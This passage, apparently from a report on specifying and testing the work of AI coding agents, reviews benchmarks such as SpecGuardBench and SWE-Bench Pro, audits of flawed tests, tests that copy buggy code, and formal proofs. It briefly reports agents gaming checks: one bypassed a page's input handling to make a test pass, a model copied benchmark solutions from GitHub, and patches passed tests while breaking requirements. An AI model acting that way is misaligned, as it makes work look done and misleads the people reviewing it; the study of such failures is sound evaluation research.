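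Zhong and colleagues reused these violations as their valid alternatives. A program that breaks a neighbouring requirement still satisfies the one being checked, so a sound check must accept it. For example, an export that wrongly includes cancelled orders violates line 5 but can still date every order by New York time, as line 3 requires. A check for line 3 that compares the whole file with a reference file would wrongly reject this export because of the cancelled orders.

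The agent receives the requirement, the repository and a reference implementation, with instructions to treat the requirement as the standard. In the main experiment the reference is correct, but the agent isn't told that. The agent submits a generator of test scenarios and a set of checks that must work on any scenario, much like a property-based test.

One task comes from astropy, an astronomy library. A function must raise an error unless its input is `None`, a string or a cosmology object, but the violating implementation also accepts numbers. The original tests don't include a number as input. GPT-5.6-sol's submission tests several numbers and requires an error for each. It sets no requirement for the permitted inputs because the specification sentence doesn't say what should happen to them.

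Zhong and colleagues report three rates:

- The *detection rate* is the share of tasks in which the checks reject the violating implementation.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share in which they reject the correct implementation or a valid alternative.
- The *faithfulness rate* is the share in which they reject the violating implementation and accept all the others.

A check that rejects everything would score 100% on detection and 0% on faithfulness. In terms of the three sets, a missed violation is a false acceptance and a false alarm is a false rejection.

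| Model | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness | Coverage | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 84.3% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 82.0% | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 72.4% | $1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 75.1% | $0.43 |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Faithfulness is 11 to 22 points below detection because many checks that caught the violation also rejected a valid program. A benchmark that measured only detection would put GPT-5.6-sol nearly eight points ahead of GLM-5.3, but the two are level on faithfulness, given an uncertainty of about seven points. GPT-5.6-sol's scenarios ran 82% of the relevant code paths, but more than a third of its submissions were unfaithful.

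False alarms, which come from checks for something that isn't in the requirement, account for roughly 40% to 60% of each agent's failures. Public benchmarks can contain such checks too. Some tests in the collection that Egashira and colleagues started from expected a crash at a particular line of code.

Tests can miss a violation because their scenarios never trigger it or because their checks don't detect it. To separate these causes, Zhong and colleagues kept the agents' checks and, where the formats matched, replaced their scenarios with ones known to expose the violation. This repaired about two-thirds of GPT-5.6-sol's misses and half of GLM-5.3's, but about three-quarters of the misses remained for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Overall, poor scenarios explain at most 33% to 42% of failures, depending on the agent.

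In one task, the edges of a histogram's bins in the plotting library seaborn should lie halfway between whole numbers. The violating implementation keeps the outermost edges in place but shifts the others by 0.1, so a test that checks only the range or the number of bins will miss the violation.

TestSuiteBench seems to show the opposite, since its agents mostly wrote valid tests but missed faults because they tried too few combinations of inputs. The tasks differ enough to explain this. An agent testing one sentence can concentrate on it, while an agent testing a whole specification, typically 23 sections long, will leave gaps. The scoring also differs, because a single false alarm fails the whole submission in SpecGuardBench, whereas TestSuiteBench removes the invalid test and scores the rest.

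SpecGuardBench's main weakness is that models built it. Claude Opus 5 wrote the violations and GPT-5.6-sol approved them, and both were then among the agents tested. Opus doesn't seem to have benefited, as its detection rate is the lowest of the four. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks and confirmed 98% of the models' decisions. Still, the requirements are ordinary sentences, so some false alarms may come from a defensible reading that differs from the one the models used to build the tasks.

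The faithfulness rates are probably too high for another reason. Each task has only a few valid alternatives, so a check that is too strict in a way they don't reveal goes unnoticed. But the violations are harder to find than average, because each one had already passed the original tests.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks, using the implementation that violates the requirement as the reference. They kept the same instructions to follow the requirement. Each cell shows the result with the correct reference, then with the violating one.

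| Model | Faithfulness | Detection | Rejects the correct implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |

Every agent lost 19 to 31 points of faithfulness. When a check written by Claude Opus 5 or GLM-5.3 rejected the reference implementation, the agent usually treated the check as wrong. The final checks from these two agents therefore often accepted the violation, and their detection fell sharply. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the implementation as wrong, although it was correct here, and their detection hardly changed. But they also added conditions that aren't in the requirement, so their checks rejected the correct implementation far more often.

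Zhong and colleagues conclude that all four agents tend to mirror the implementation they see. The evidence is strong for Opus and GLM-5.3. It is weaker for the other two because their checks often rejected both the wrong program and the right one, and checks that simply copied the wrong program's behaviour would have accepted the wrong program.

Copying could happen in the export like this. The agent dates orders by UTC, then reads its own code to decide what to test. It creates Ana's order from 23:59 on New Year's Eve, runs the export and finds the order in the 2026 file. It then writes a test that checks for the order in that file, and the test passes. If a programmer later corrects the time zone, the test fails and makes the correction look like a mistake.

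Mutation testing wouldn't help, because it treats the existing code as correct. If someone changed the export from UTC to New York time as a deliberate "fault", this test would kill the mutant and raise the mutation score.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this kind of copying on real bugs in the same 318 Java methods. One method was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their content, but wrongly returned "false" when they were stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "false". On average, models given the buggy code wrote 138 tests that passed only on the buggy version and 104 that exposed the bug, compared with 16 and 304 when given the corrected code. These models date from 2025, but SpecGuardBench results suggest that newer ones have the same problem.

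Such tests can also remain in a project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they would fail if someone fixed it, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault. The method somewhat favored fault-enforcing tests over fault-revealing ones, because the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or ran out of attempts. But ordinary test-generation tools work this way too.

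An agent that misreads a specification can repeat the mistake in both its code and its tests, even if it writes the tests without looking at the code, as in WiseSpec's circular tests. The table assumes that the export wrongly uses UTC and shows what different authors would expect for Ana's order.

| Who writes the test | Where the order should be, according to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, from its code | The 2026 file | Passes |
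| The same agent, from the request and its own assumption | The 2026 file | Passes |
| A second agent, from the request alone | Either file, depending on its guess | Passes or fails |
| A second agent, from line 3 | The 2025 file | Fails and exposes the mistake |

### Keeping the tests independent

Writing the tests before the code is the simplest precaution, because the agent then has no code to copy. The tests and code can still share a misreading of the specification, and none of these studies measured the effect of writing tests first on its own. Writing tests first can also turn a bad test into a requirement. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test that typed text into a web page before the page was ready, so the input was lost. The agent bypassed the page's normal input handling to make the test pass. Similarly, if the first test for the export expected Ana's order in the 2026 file,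 an agent would probably build an export that uses UTC.

Another precaution is to have a second agent write the tests without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this with the buggy Java methods, having a model describe what each method was supposed to do and then generating tests from the description instead of the code. The number of tests asserting the bug fell from 138 to 113, and the number exposing it rose from 104 to 187. When they supplied the code along with the description, the number asserting the bug rose to 146, so hiding the code seems to matter. The improvement was limited partly because the model had written the description from the buggy code.

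Hiding the code is not enough if the second agent has too little information. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, no tester saw the code, and the same model wrote the tests in each condition below. The 30 faulty programs came from five of the experiment's eight core tasks, each of which asked for a small Python function.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 of 30 |
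| The request, with instructions to plan its tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with instructions to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

After failing tests guided repairs to the code, programs were correct 38 percentage points more often with the list than with the edge-case instructions. The list also reduced false alarms. On three trickier tasks, none of the tests based on it rejected correct code, compared with 33% of the edge-case tester's checks.

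The gain would probably be smaller for the export. The model that wrote the code had seen only the short request, so it also learned rules from the failing tests that it had never been given. Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose requests leave out important edge cases. On eight algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, the models made no mistakes for the tests to catch. But the results fit the time-zone example well, because a second agent needs line 3 and may not help if it only rereads the original sentence.

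For the export, the second agent could receive the five lines and instructions for requesting a file, but not the code that produces the file. If the two agents share a repository, somebody has to block the second agent's access to that code. SpecGuardBench can't show how much this would help newer agents, because all of its agents saw an implementation.

If line 3 itself said UTC, a second agent wouldn't notice the mistake, but the owner could catch it by answering a question such as "Ana ordered at 23:59 on 31 December in New York. Which year's file should include it?"

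None of these studies measured how well people approve tests. Haeri and Ghelichi mention TiCoder, an earlier system that asks a person to clarify intent through tests, but don't compare it with their method. Charoosaei and colleagues call for manual validation, but their experiment simulates only a developer who skips it. Approval probably works best on a handful of examples, because the owner can carefully check the expected results in five scenarios but is unlikely to give several hundred tests the same attention.

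## What benchmark audits show about descriptions and tests

People who build benchmarks for coding agents have the shop owner's problem on a larger scale. Each task needs a description of what to build and tests that accept every program the description permits. Because many agents attempt the same tasks, auditors can compare the failed attempts with the description and the tests to work out what caused the failures. Several teams did this in 2026 and often found that the description or the tests were at fault.

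### How a repository benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue and the pull request that resolved it, meaning the set of changes a developer proposed and the project accepted. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that grade the agent's patch:

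- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch didn't break other features.

A patch solves the task only if it passes every test in both sets. In the notation for new features, the fail-to-pass tests sample $\Delta D$, and the pass-to-pass tests sample $D_i$, the behaviour that should stay the same.

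The fail-to-pass tests usually come from the original pull request, so their author wrote them to confirm one particular solution. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original developer created that is not named in the issue. A patch that reads type hints correctly but uses another name fails with an import error before any test runs. A test for the shop's export would fail the same way if it imported `orders_to_csv` and the agent had called its function `export_orders`.

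A test can also require behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue in the web framework Django in which a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The issue requires only that the field not crash, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". A developer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the test.

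### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

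- 49 had tests that enforced details of one implementation.
- 26 had tests for functions that the description left out. In one case, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the description covered only one of them.
- 7 had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. That is more than the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

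Agents can pass some of these tests if they saw the solution during training. One task required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

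OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. These tasks had tests that were too strict or checked too little, or descriptions that were misleading or omitted requirements.

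Agents can still pass some of the broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it couldn't have exceeded 70% if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some broken tasks are too easy because an incomplete patch passes, and agents presumably pass others by guessing or remembering details missing from the description.

OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests, since it sells the models that fail them, but Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University reached similar figures by another method. They had two models from different companies judge whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer who had read only the description would pass the tests. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified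 tasks and 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% passed. This is an upper bound on the share that were correct, because a looser test also lets some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

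### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed

Scale AI released a corrected version of its SWE-Bench Pro benchmark in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Most of the repairs, 228 in all, fixed faults in the grading scripts or the test environment, not in the descriptions. Another 119 mostly added short statements of what the hidden tests already required, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

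They required each description to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, but not how the original solution achieved it. They did not change a test to suit a description. If a test depended on how the original developer had written the code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the solution. For each revised description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote an implementation from the text. The revision was kept only if that implementation passed the hidden tests.

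In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When it couldn't read an application's name, the test required "Sample", but agents following the description returned "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task. The revised description said to remove the ".app" extension, and all five systems in the comparison then passed the unchanged test. Dan and colleagues report results for 27 repaired descriptions. Before the repair, every agent they had tested failed 18 of these tasks, and afterwards all the frontier systems solved 15. Newer models may account for part of this improvement.

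On the 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the lowest-scoring of eleven systems scored 87.2%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the tasks, models and test conditions all changed. V2, for example, blocks internet access. In an earlier round, a model had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it could solve only 237 of those without access to GitHub.

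The audits disagree about how many of the 731 tasks are faulty, mainly because they count different things. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, has the lowest count because it removes only tasks with published evidence that they are faulty.

| Who counted | What they counted | Tasks out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks with published evidence of a specific fault | 113 (15%) |
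| OpenAI's agent review | Broken tasks | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken tasks | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that reject some reasonable solution | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks they repaired or discarded for any reason | 480 (66%) |

### Patches that pass but violate the description

Most of these audits started from failures. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined successes. For each patch that had passed a benchmark's tests, their system TestJack did the following:

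1. An agent split the task description into separate requirements and looked for ones that the benchmark's tests didn't cover.
2. It wrote new tests for requirements that the patch seemed to violate.
3. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and the patch failed it.
4. A second agent compared each remaining test with the description and threw out tests that asked for more than the description did.

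The third step guards against wrong expected results, and the fourth is meant to stop the reference solution's arbitrary choices from becoming requirements. TestJack found at least one violation in 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%). One patch, which was supposed to make a compressed file smaller, cut off the end of the data and ruined the file. It passed because the benchmark's test compared only the sizes.

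The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks. It was highest, at 53.6%, on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long projects, but that figure is based on only 28 passing patches for two tasks. The low rate on SWE-bench Verified may reflect its short issues, which contain fewer requirements for a patch to violate, or differences between the models used in the runs, rather than better tests.

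A violation can be quite small. One patch failed because it couldn't reverse an array by assigning the array to itself backwards, which few users would ever try. Models also wrote and judged the tests, so the 34.4% depends on how strictly they read the descriptions. TestJack assumes that

$$\text{tests} \subseteq \text{description} \subseteq \text{reference solution}$$

where each term stands for the behaviour it covers. The other audits found that the first inclusion often fails, because tests require things that the description leaves out. TestJack doesn't look for correct patches that such tests rejected. Its corrected scores, such as a drop from 51.4% to 36.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, therefore remove undeserved passes but don't restore undeserved failures.

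DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch instead of taken from old pull requests, but Yao and colleagues still found under-specified descriptions among them. One description requires a program to accept output settings such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, which have a format, a colon and a file name. It doesn't specify what should happen if the file name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many agents' patches don't, and no test checks it. TestJack reports such cases as faults in the description and doesn't count them against the patch.

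The difference is hard to apply consistently. In a reduced version of TestJack, a test that exposed one patch as wrong was also used to judge all the other patches for the same task. On DeepSWE, this version rejected 1,822 patches. The full version rejected 1,240, including only half of those 1,822. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to under-specified descriptions. When a description only implies a requirement, it can be unclear whether a patch is wrong, even with a reference solution.

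### What benchmarks call a feature

SWE-bench consists mostly of bug fixes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 200 feature tasks in *FeatureBench* by removing existing features from 24 Python projects. For each feature, they ran its tests, recorded which functions the program called, and removed the ones that no other feature needed. They then checked that the feature's tests failed, that sampled tests for other features still passed, and that all of these tests passed once the code was restored. SpecGuardBench builds on these tasks.

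For the export, this would mean deleting the feature from a shop that already has it and describing what was deleted. The description would include the function's name, location in the project, and input and output types, perhaps `export_orders(customer_id: int, year: int) -> str`. Including these details prevents failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Zhou and colleagues claim that it also guarantees a correct implementation will pass the tests, which seems too strong because a signature doesn't settle whether the file has one row per order or per item. They take the rest of the description from the code's documentation, which a model writes if it is missing.

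FeatureBench tasks were hard even with clear interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of them, compared with 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench, although it passed about 43% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average FeatureBench task. Newer models probably do better.

Other feature benchmarks measure something else. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared three of them and two collections of bug fixes.

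| Benchmark | What counts as implementing a feature | Does the agent get names and signatures? |
|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench | Adding new components, such as functions or classes | Yes |
| FeatBench | Changing existing functions without adding or deleting any | No |
| FeatureBench | Restoring at least 100 lines that the researchers removed | In most tasks |

Adding a new CSV export resembles an FEA-Bench task, while changing the existing PDF download to produce CSV is closer to a FeatBench task. Shayanfar and colleagues measured how widely each reference solution spreads across the project, how much code it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Any two of the five benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches tended to be larger than the reference solutions on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. A high score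 for "feature implementation" on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent implements another kind of feature, or how well it performs when it has to choose its own interfaces.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

*Research Update* (2025) from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared how often agents' code passed tests with how often it was good enough to use. The agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of the model's patches by hand and found none that a project could merge without changes. The code often worked, but it lacked tests, had the wrong formatting or was poorly written.

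A larger study by METR followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects that SWE-bench Verified tasks come from, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for those tasks, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests (METR, 2026). Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them judge human-written patches and adjusted for this noise. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

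The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to do what the issue required. Many rejections were for functional errors that the tests had missed, not for style. Code quality, though, isn't covered in the issue and mostly can't be measured by tests, so standards for it belong in a project's definition of done.

Newer agents may do better than the ones tested, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tested agents also had one attempt each, while a human contributor would get comments and revise the patch. For this reason, METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A small software company may also accept code that scikit-learn's maintainers would send back.

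### Reading a test result in ordinary development

Suppose the programmer who maintains the shop has written a test that expects the exported file to be called `orders-2025.csv`, but the agent's file is called `export.csv`. The five-line specification doesn't give a name. Aggarwal and Hu's question applies here too: could a competent developer who had read the specification and knew the project have written a correct program that failed this test? If the shop's other downloads all follow the pattern `invoices-2025.csv`, the agent should probably have noticed. Otherwise, the specification or the test is at fault. The owner can add the name to the specification or remove it from the test, depending on whether the name matters to anyone.

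If the agent were told to "fix the failing test," it would change the name and the test would pass. This would hide the fact that the specification is still missing a requirement that the next person working on the export would need.

A passed test checks only the requirements it covers, so it needs a different question. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose recording five things about the evidence behind a claim that a patch is correct. They used them to classify 33 studies and audits of automatic repair and coding agents. The last column applies them to the test that uses Ana's order from 23:59 on New Year's Eve.

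| What to record | Question | For Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and visibility of the test | Who wrote it, and did the agent see it or its results? | If the agent saw it while working, it may have fitted the code to this one order |
| Behaviour covered | Which cases does it sample? | One order at one midnight, with nothing about tax rates or other customers |
| Source of the expected result | Where did the right answer come from? | Line 3 of the specification, or the agent's own code |
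| Execution | Did the test really run, on the right version? | A skipped test can look like a passed one |
| Final judgment | Who decides what a disagreement means? | The owner |

Wu and colleagues cite an old repair experiment on the programming language PHP to show why execution belongs in the list. In that experiment, the patched PHP interpreter helped judge its own tests. Wu and colleagues have not tested whether their record saves reviewers work, and no independent raters checked how they classified the studies. The second and third rows are probably the most useful for a feature like the export, and they take a minute to fill in.

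### Are curated descriptions too clear?

Real requests are vague, so a benchmark that repairs its descriptions might measure how well agents work from clear specifications, which they seldom receive. Scale AI made this argument when it introduced SWE-Bench Pro, saying that other benchmarks often remove ambiguous issues and so don't reflect how developers work. But V2 now adds missing requirements to its descriptions. FeatureBench also supplies function signatures, which a non-programmer such as a shop owner wouldn't write.

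The objection is right about what the scores mean. A 99.4% score on V2 is some evidence of how an agent performs when it has the five lines, but little evidence of how one performs when it has only "Let users export their orders as CSV".

Leaving requirements out of the description and keeping them in hidden tests doesn't make a task realistic. A developer with a vague request can ask what the customer wants, or show a first version and get feedback. An agent facing a hidden test for `get_annotation` can do neither, so it has to guess the name or remember it. Leaving out some details is fair, because a careful reader could infer them from the surrounding code. OpenAI's investigators had access to the code for this reason. Aggarwal and Hu's judges didn't have the code, so they may have flagged some reasonable tests.

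A benchmark can test both skills if it measures them separately, as HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar do with simulated users. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to choose evaluation tasks that resemble changes they have already made, and to check how much information each description gives away. The shop could take a feature it delivered last year and run an agent once with the original one-line request and once with everything the team had learned by the end. The difference in results would show how much the agent depends on someone writing those details down.

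## Formal specifications and proofs

However many details the shop's team writes down, tests check only the cases that a person wrote or a program generated. A proof can cover every order a customer could place. It needs a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a language with exact logical rules, so that software can check the proof.

### A contract for one function

Suppose the export has a function that picks the items for the file:

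```
def select_rows(items, customer, year):
    rows = []
    for item in items:
        if belongs(item, customer, year):
            rows.append(item)
    return rows
```

`belongs` returns true if the item is from one of this customer's orders, the order falls in this year by New York time, and nobody has cancelled it.

Programmers often call a function's formal specification its contract. A *precondition* must hold before the function runs. Here, `items` must contain every item the shop has sold, once each, and the code that calls `select_rows` must ensure this. A *postcondition* must hold for the result whenever the precondition held.

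An agent might write the following postcondition, in which $c$ is the customer and $\forall$ means "for every":

$$\forall x \in \text{rows}:\ \text{customer}(x) = c$$

A specification that requires every row in a file to be an item the customer ordered is far too weak. An empty file satisfies it, because there are no rows to violate the requirement.

A first repair is to require that an item has a row if and only if it belongs in the file. This rules out the empty file, but a file that lists each of Ana's six items twice still satisfies it, and Ana would declare twice what she spent. Counting the rows fixes that. For year $y$ and every possible item $x$,

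$$\text{count}(x, \text{rows}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in \text{items and belongs}(x, c, y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To prove this, a verifier also needs a loop *invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. It can't try every possible list, because a list can have any length. Here the invariant is that `rows` contains, once each, exactly those items examined so far that belong in the file. This holds at the start, when no items have been examined and `rows` is empty. Each pass preserves it, because the loop adds the next item if it belongs and skips it otherwise. At the end the loop has examined every item, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

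Experts also miss weak postconditions. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty result always satisfied it. An automated check found the flaw by altering correct outputs and testing whether they still satisfied the specification. Even without a working export, one could delete a row from Ana's correct file and find that the remaining five still satisfy the first postcondition.

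### What a verifier establishes

Dafny and Lean are languages for writing programs together with specifications and proofs. Dafny uses an automatic solver to search for the proof, while in Lean a person or an agent usually writes the proof and the software checks every step. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches and says that solvers are faster but offer no recourse when they time out.

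If the proof succeeds, the result satisfies the postcondition for every input that the precondition allows. For the export, this includes the five hours on New Year's Eve that random tests usually miss.

The export can still be wrong, because a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy the first postcondition. An overly narrow precondition is just as harmful. If the agent adds "no item is cancelled" to the precondition, a function that ignores cancellations will also pass.

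The code and the repaired postcondition also both use `belongs`. If the agent wrongly used UTC in that function, the proof would still succeed because the code and the postcondition would contain the same mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a model-written specification, like a model-written test, can copy a mistake from the code. The specification should therefore have its own definition of which items belong, based on lines 3 and 5 of the owner's requirements.

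*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 small Dafny examples in which the contract doesn't match the English description. All 182 pass verification. The benchmark they came from was designed that way, so the figure doesn't estimate how common such mismatches are, but it shows that a verifier can't detect them, because the English isn't part of its input.

### The argument for intent formalization

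Lahiri's March 2026 article calls for research on *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that software can check. He argues that agents write code faster than people can read it, and many users accept it unread, so something else has to catch the mistakes. Test runners and verifiers could do so, but they need specifications, which most projects lack. The models that write code can now write specifications too. Lahiri therefore thinks the way to get reliable code is to improve specifications rather than code generation.

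He doesn't ask for full proofs everywhere. A team could choose from a range:

| Kind of specification | For the export | How software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Ana's six items give six rows | Runs the export on this one case |
| Code contract | An assertion that no row belongs to another customer | Checks every real export as it runs |
| Logical contract | The postcondition that counts rows | Tries to prove it for every permitted input |
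| Domain-specific language | A complete description of the file in a specialised notation | Generates the export code from it |

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one of the lighter approaches. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and turns these into tests. It then asks the user whether each expected result is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the duplicate.

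In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code for benchmark problems correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. This effect is large and unlikely to be chance, but the problems were small and the users could program. Like Monperrus's comparison of two programs, TiCoder can't reveal a mistake that every candidate shares.

The evidence on model-written postconditions also dates from 2024. Researchers had models write postconditions from natural-language descriptions of functions in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs. The models were of GPT-4's generation, so newer ones may do better.

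At the other end of the range, a 2025 system called 3DGen translated the written standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language, from which a compiler produced provably correct parsers. Those standards are long technical documents that engineers wrote for other engineers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for an owner who supplies one sentence.

Lahiri helped develop all three systems and acknowledges that the evidence comes mainly from benchmark problems. His argument depends most on whether models can write specifications that match what users want. Several newer benchmarks have measured this ability.

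### Specification scores and proof scores

Writing the right specification and proving that code meets it are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 189 small tasks in Lean. It compared each model-written specification with a human-checked one, using proofs where possible and tests otherwise. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was stricter, requiring a model on each of 161 tasks to prove its specification equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove that the program met the hidden specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated CLEVER with newer agents and audited it.

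In *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models wrote preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, but no proofs. The researchers ran these functions on correct and incorrect behaviour. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) supplied 2,705 specifications across 43 Lean projects and asked agents only for code and proofs. SWE-Proof covers both tasks on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. The table gives averages for SWE-Proof and the best result in each case for the others.

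| Benchmark | Correct specifications | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 2025 | 52.3% | 11.2% in one attempt, 20.1% with up to 64 rounds of correction |
| CLEVER, 2025 | 3 of 161 | 14 of 161 |
| CLEVER repeated, 2026 | 67 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| CodeSpecBench, 2026 | 47.0% of functions, 20.2% of repository issues | Not measured |
| Vero, 2026 | Supplied | 27 of 43 whole projects |
| SWE-Proof, 2026 | 56% on average over three verification tools | 94% with a correct specification supplied |

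In 2025, agents were clearly weak at writing proofs. Within about a year, they could prove most small programs correct, although in the repeat of CLEVER they also had better tools and more time than the original ten minutes. Whole projects remain difficult, and in Vero, no agent tested succeeded on ten of the 43 projects.

CLEVER's specification score of 67 is misleadingly low because, as Sosso and colleagues found, 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. On the 80 tasks with a sound reference specification, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference on 65. For 159 of all 161 tasks, it wrote a specification that the agents judged valid, counting several attempts. The 159 count relies mostly on the agents' own judgment, though the researchers inspected it.

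In 15 cases, the human-written specification used "and" where it needed "if ... then". For the export, somebody might write "for every item, the item is cancelled and it has no row", meaning "if an item is cancelled, it has no row". The first version requires every item in the shop to be cancelled. Other errors made specifications too weak, and these are easier to miss because the proof still succeeds. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

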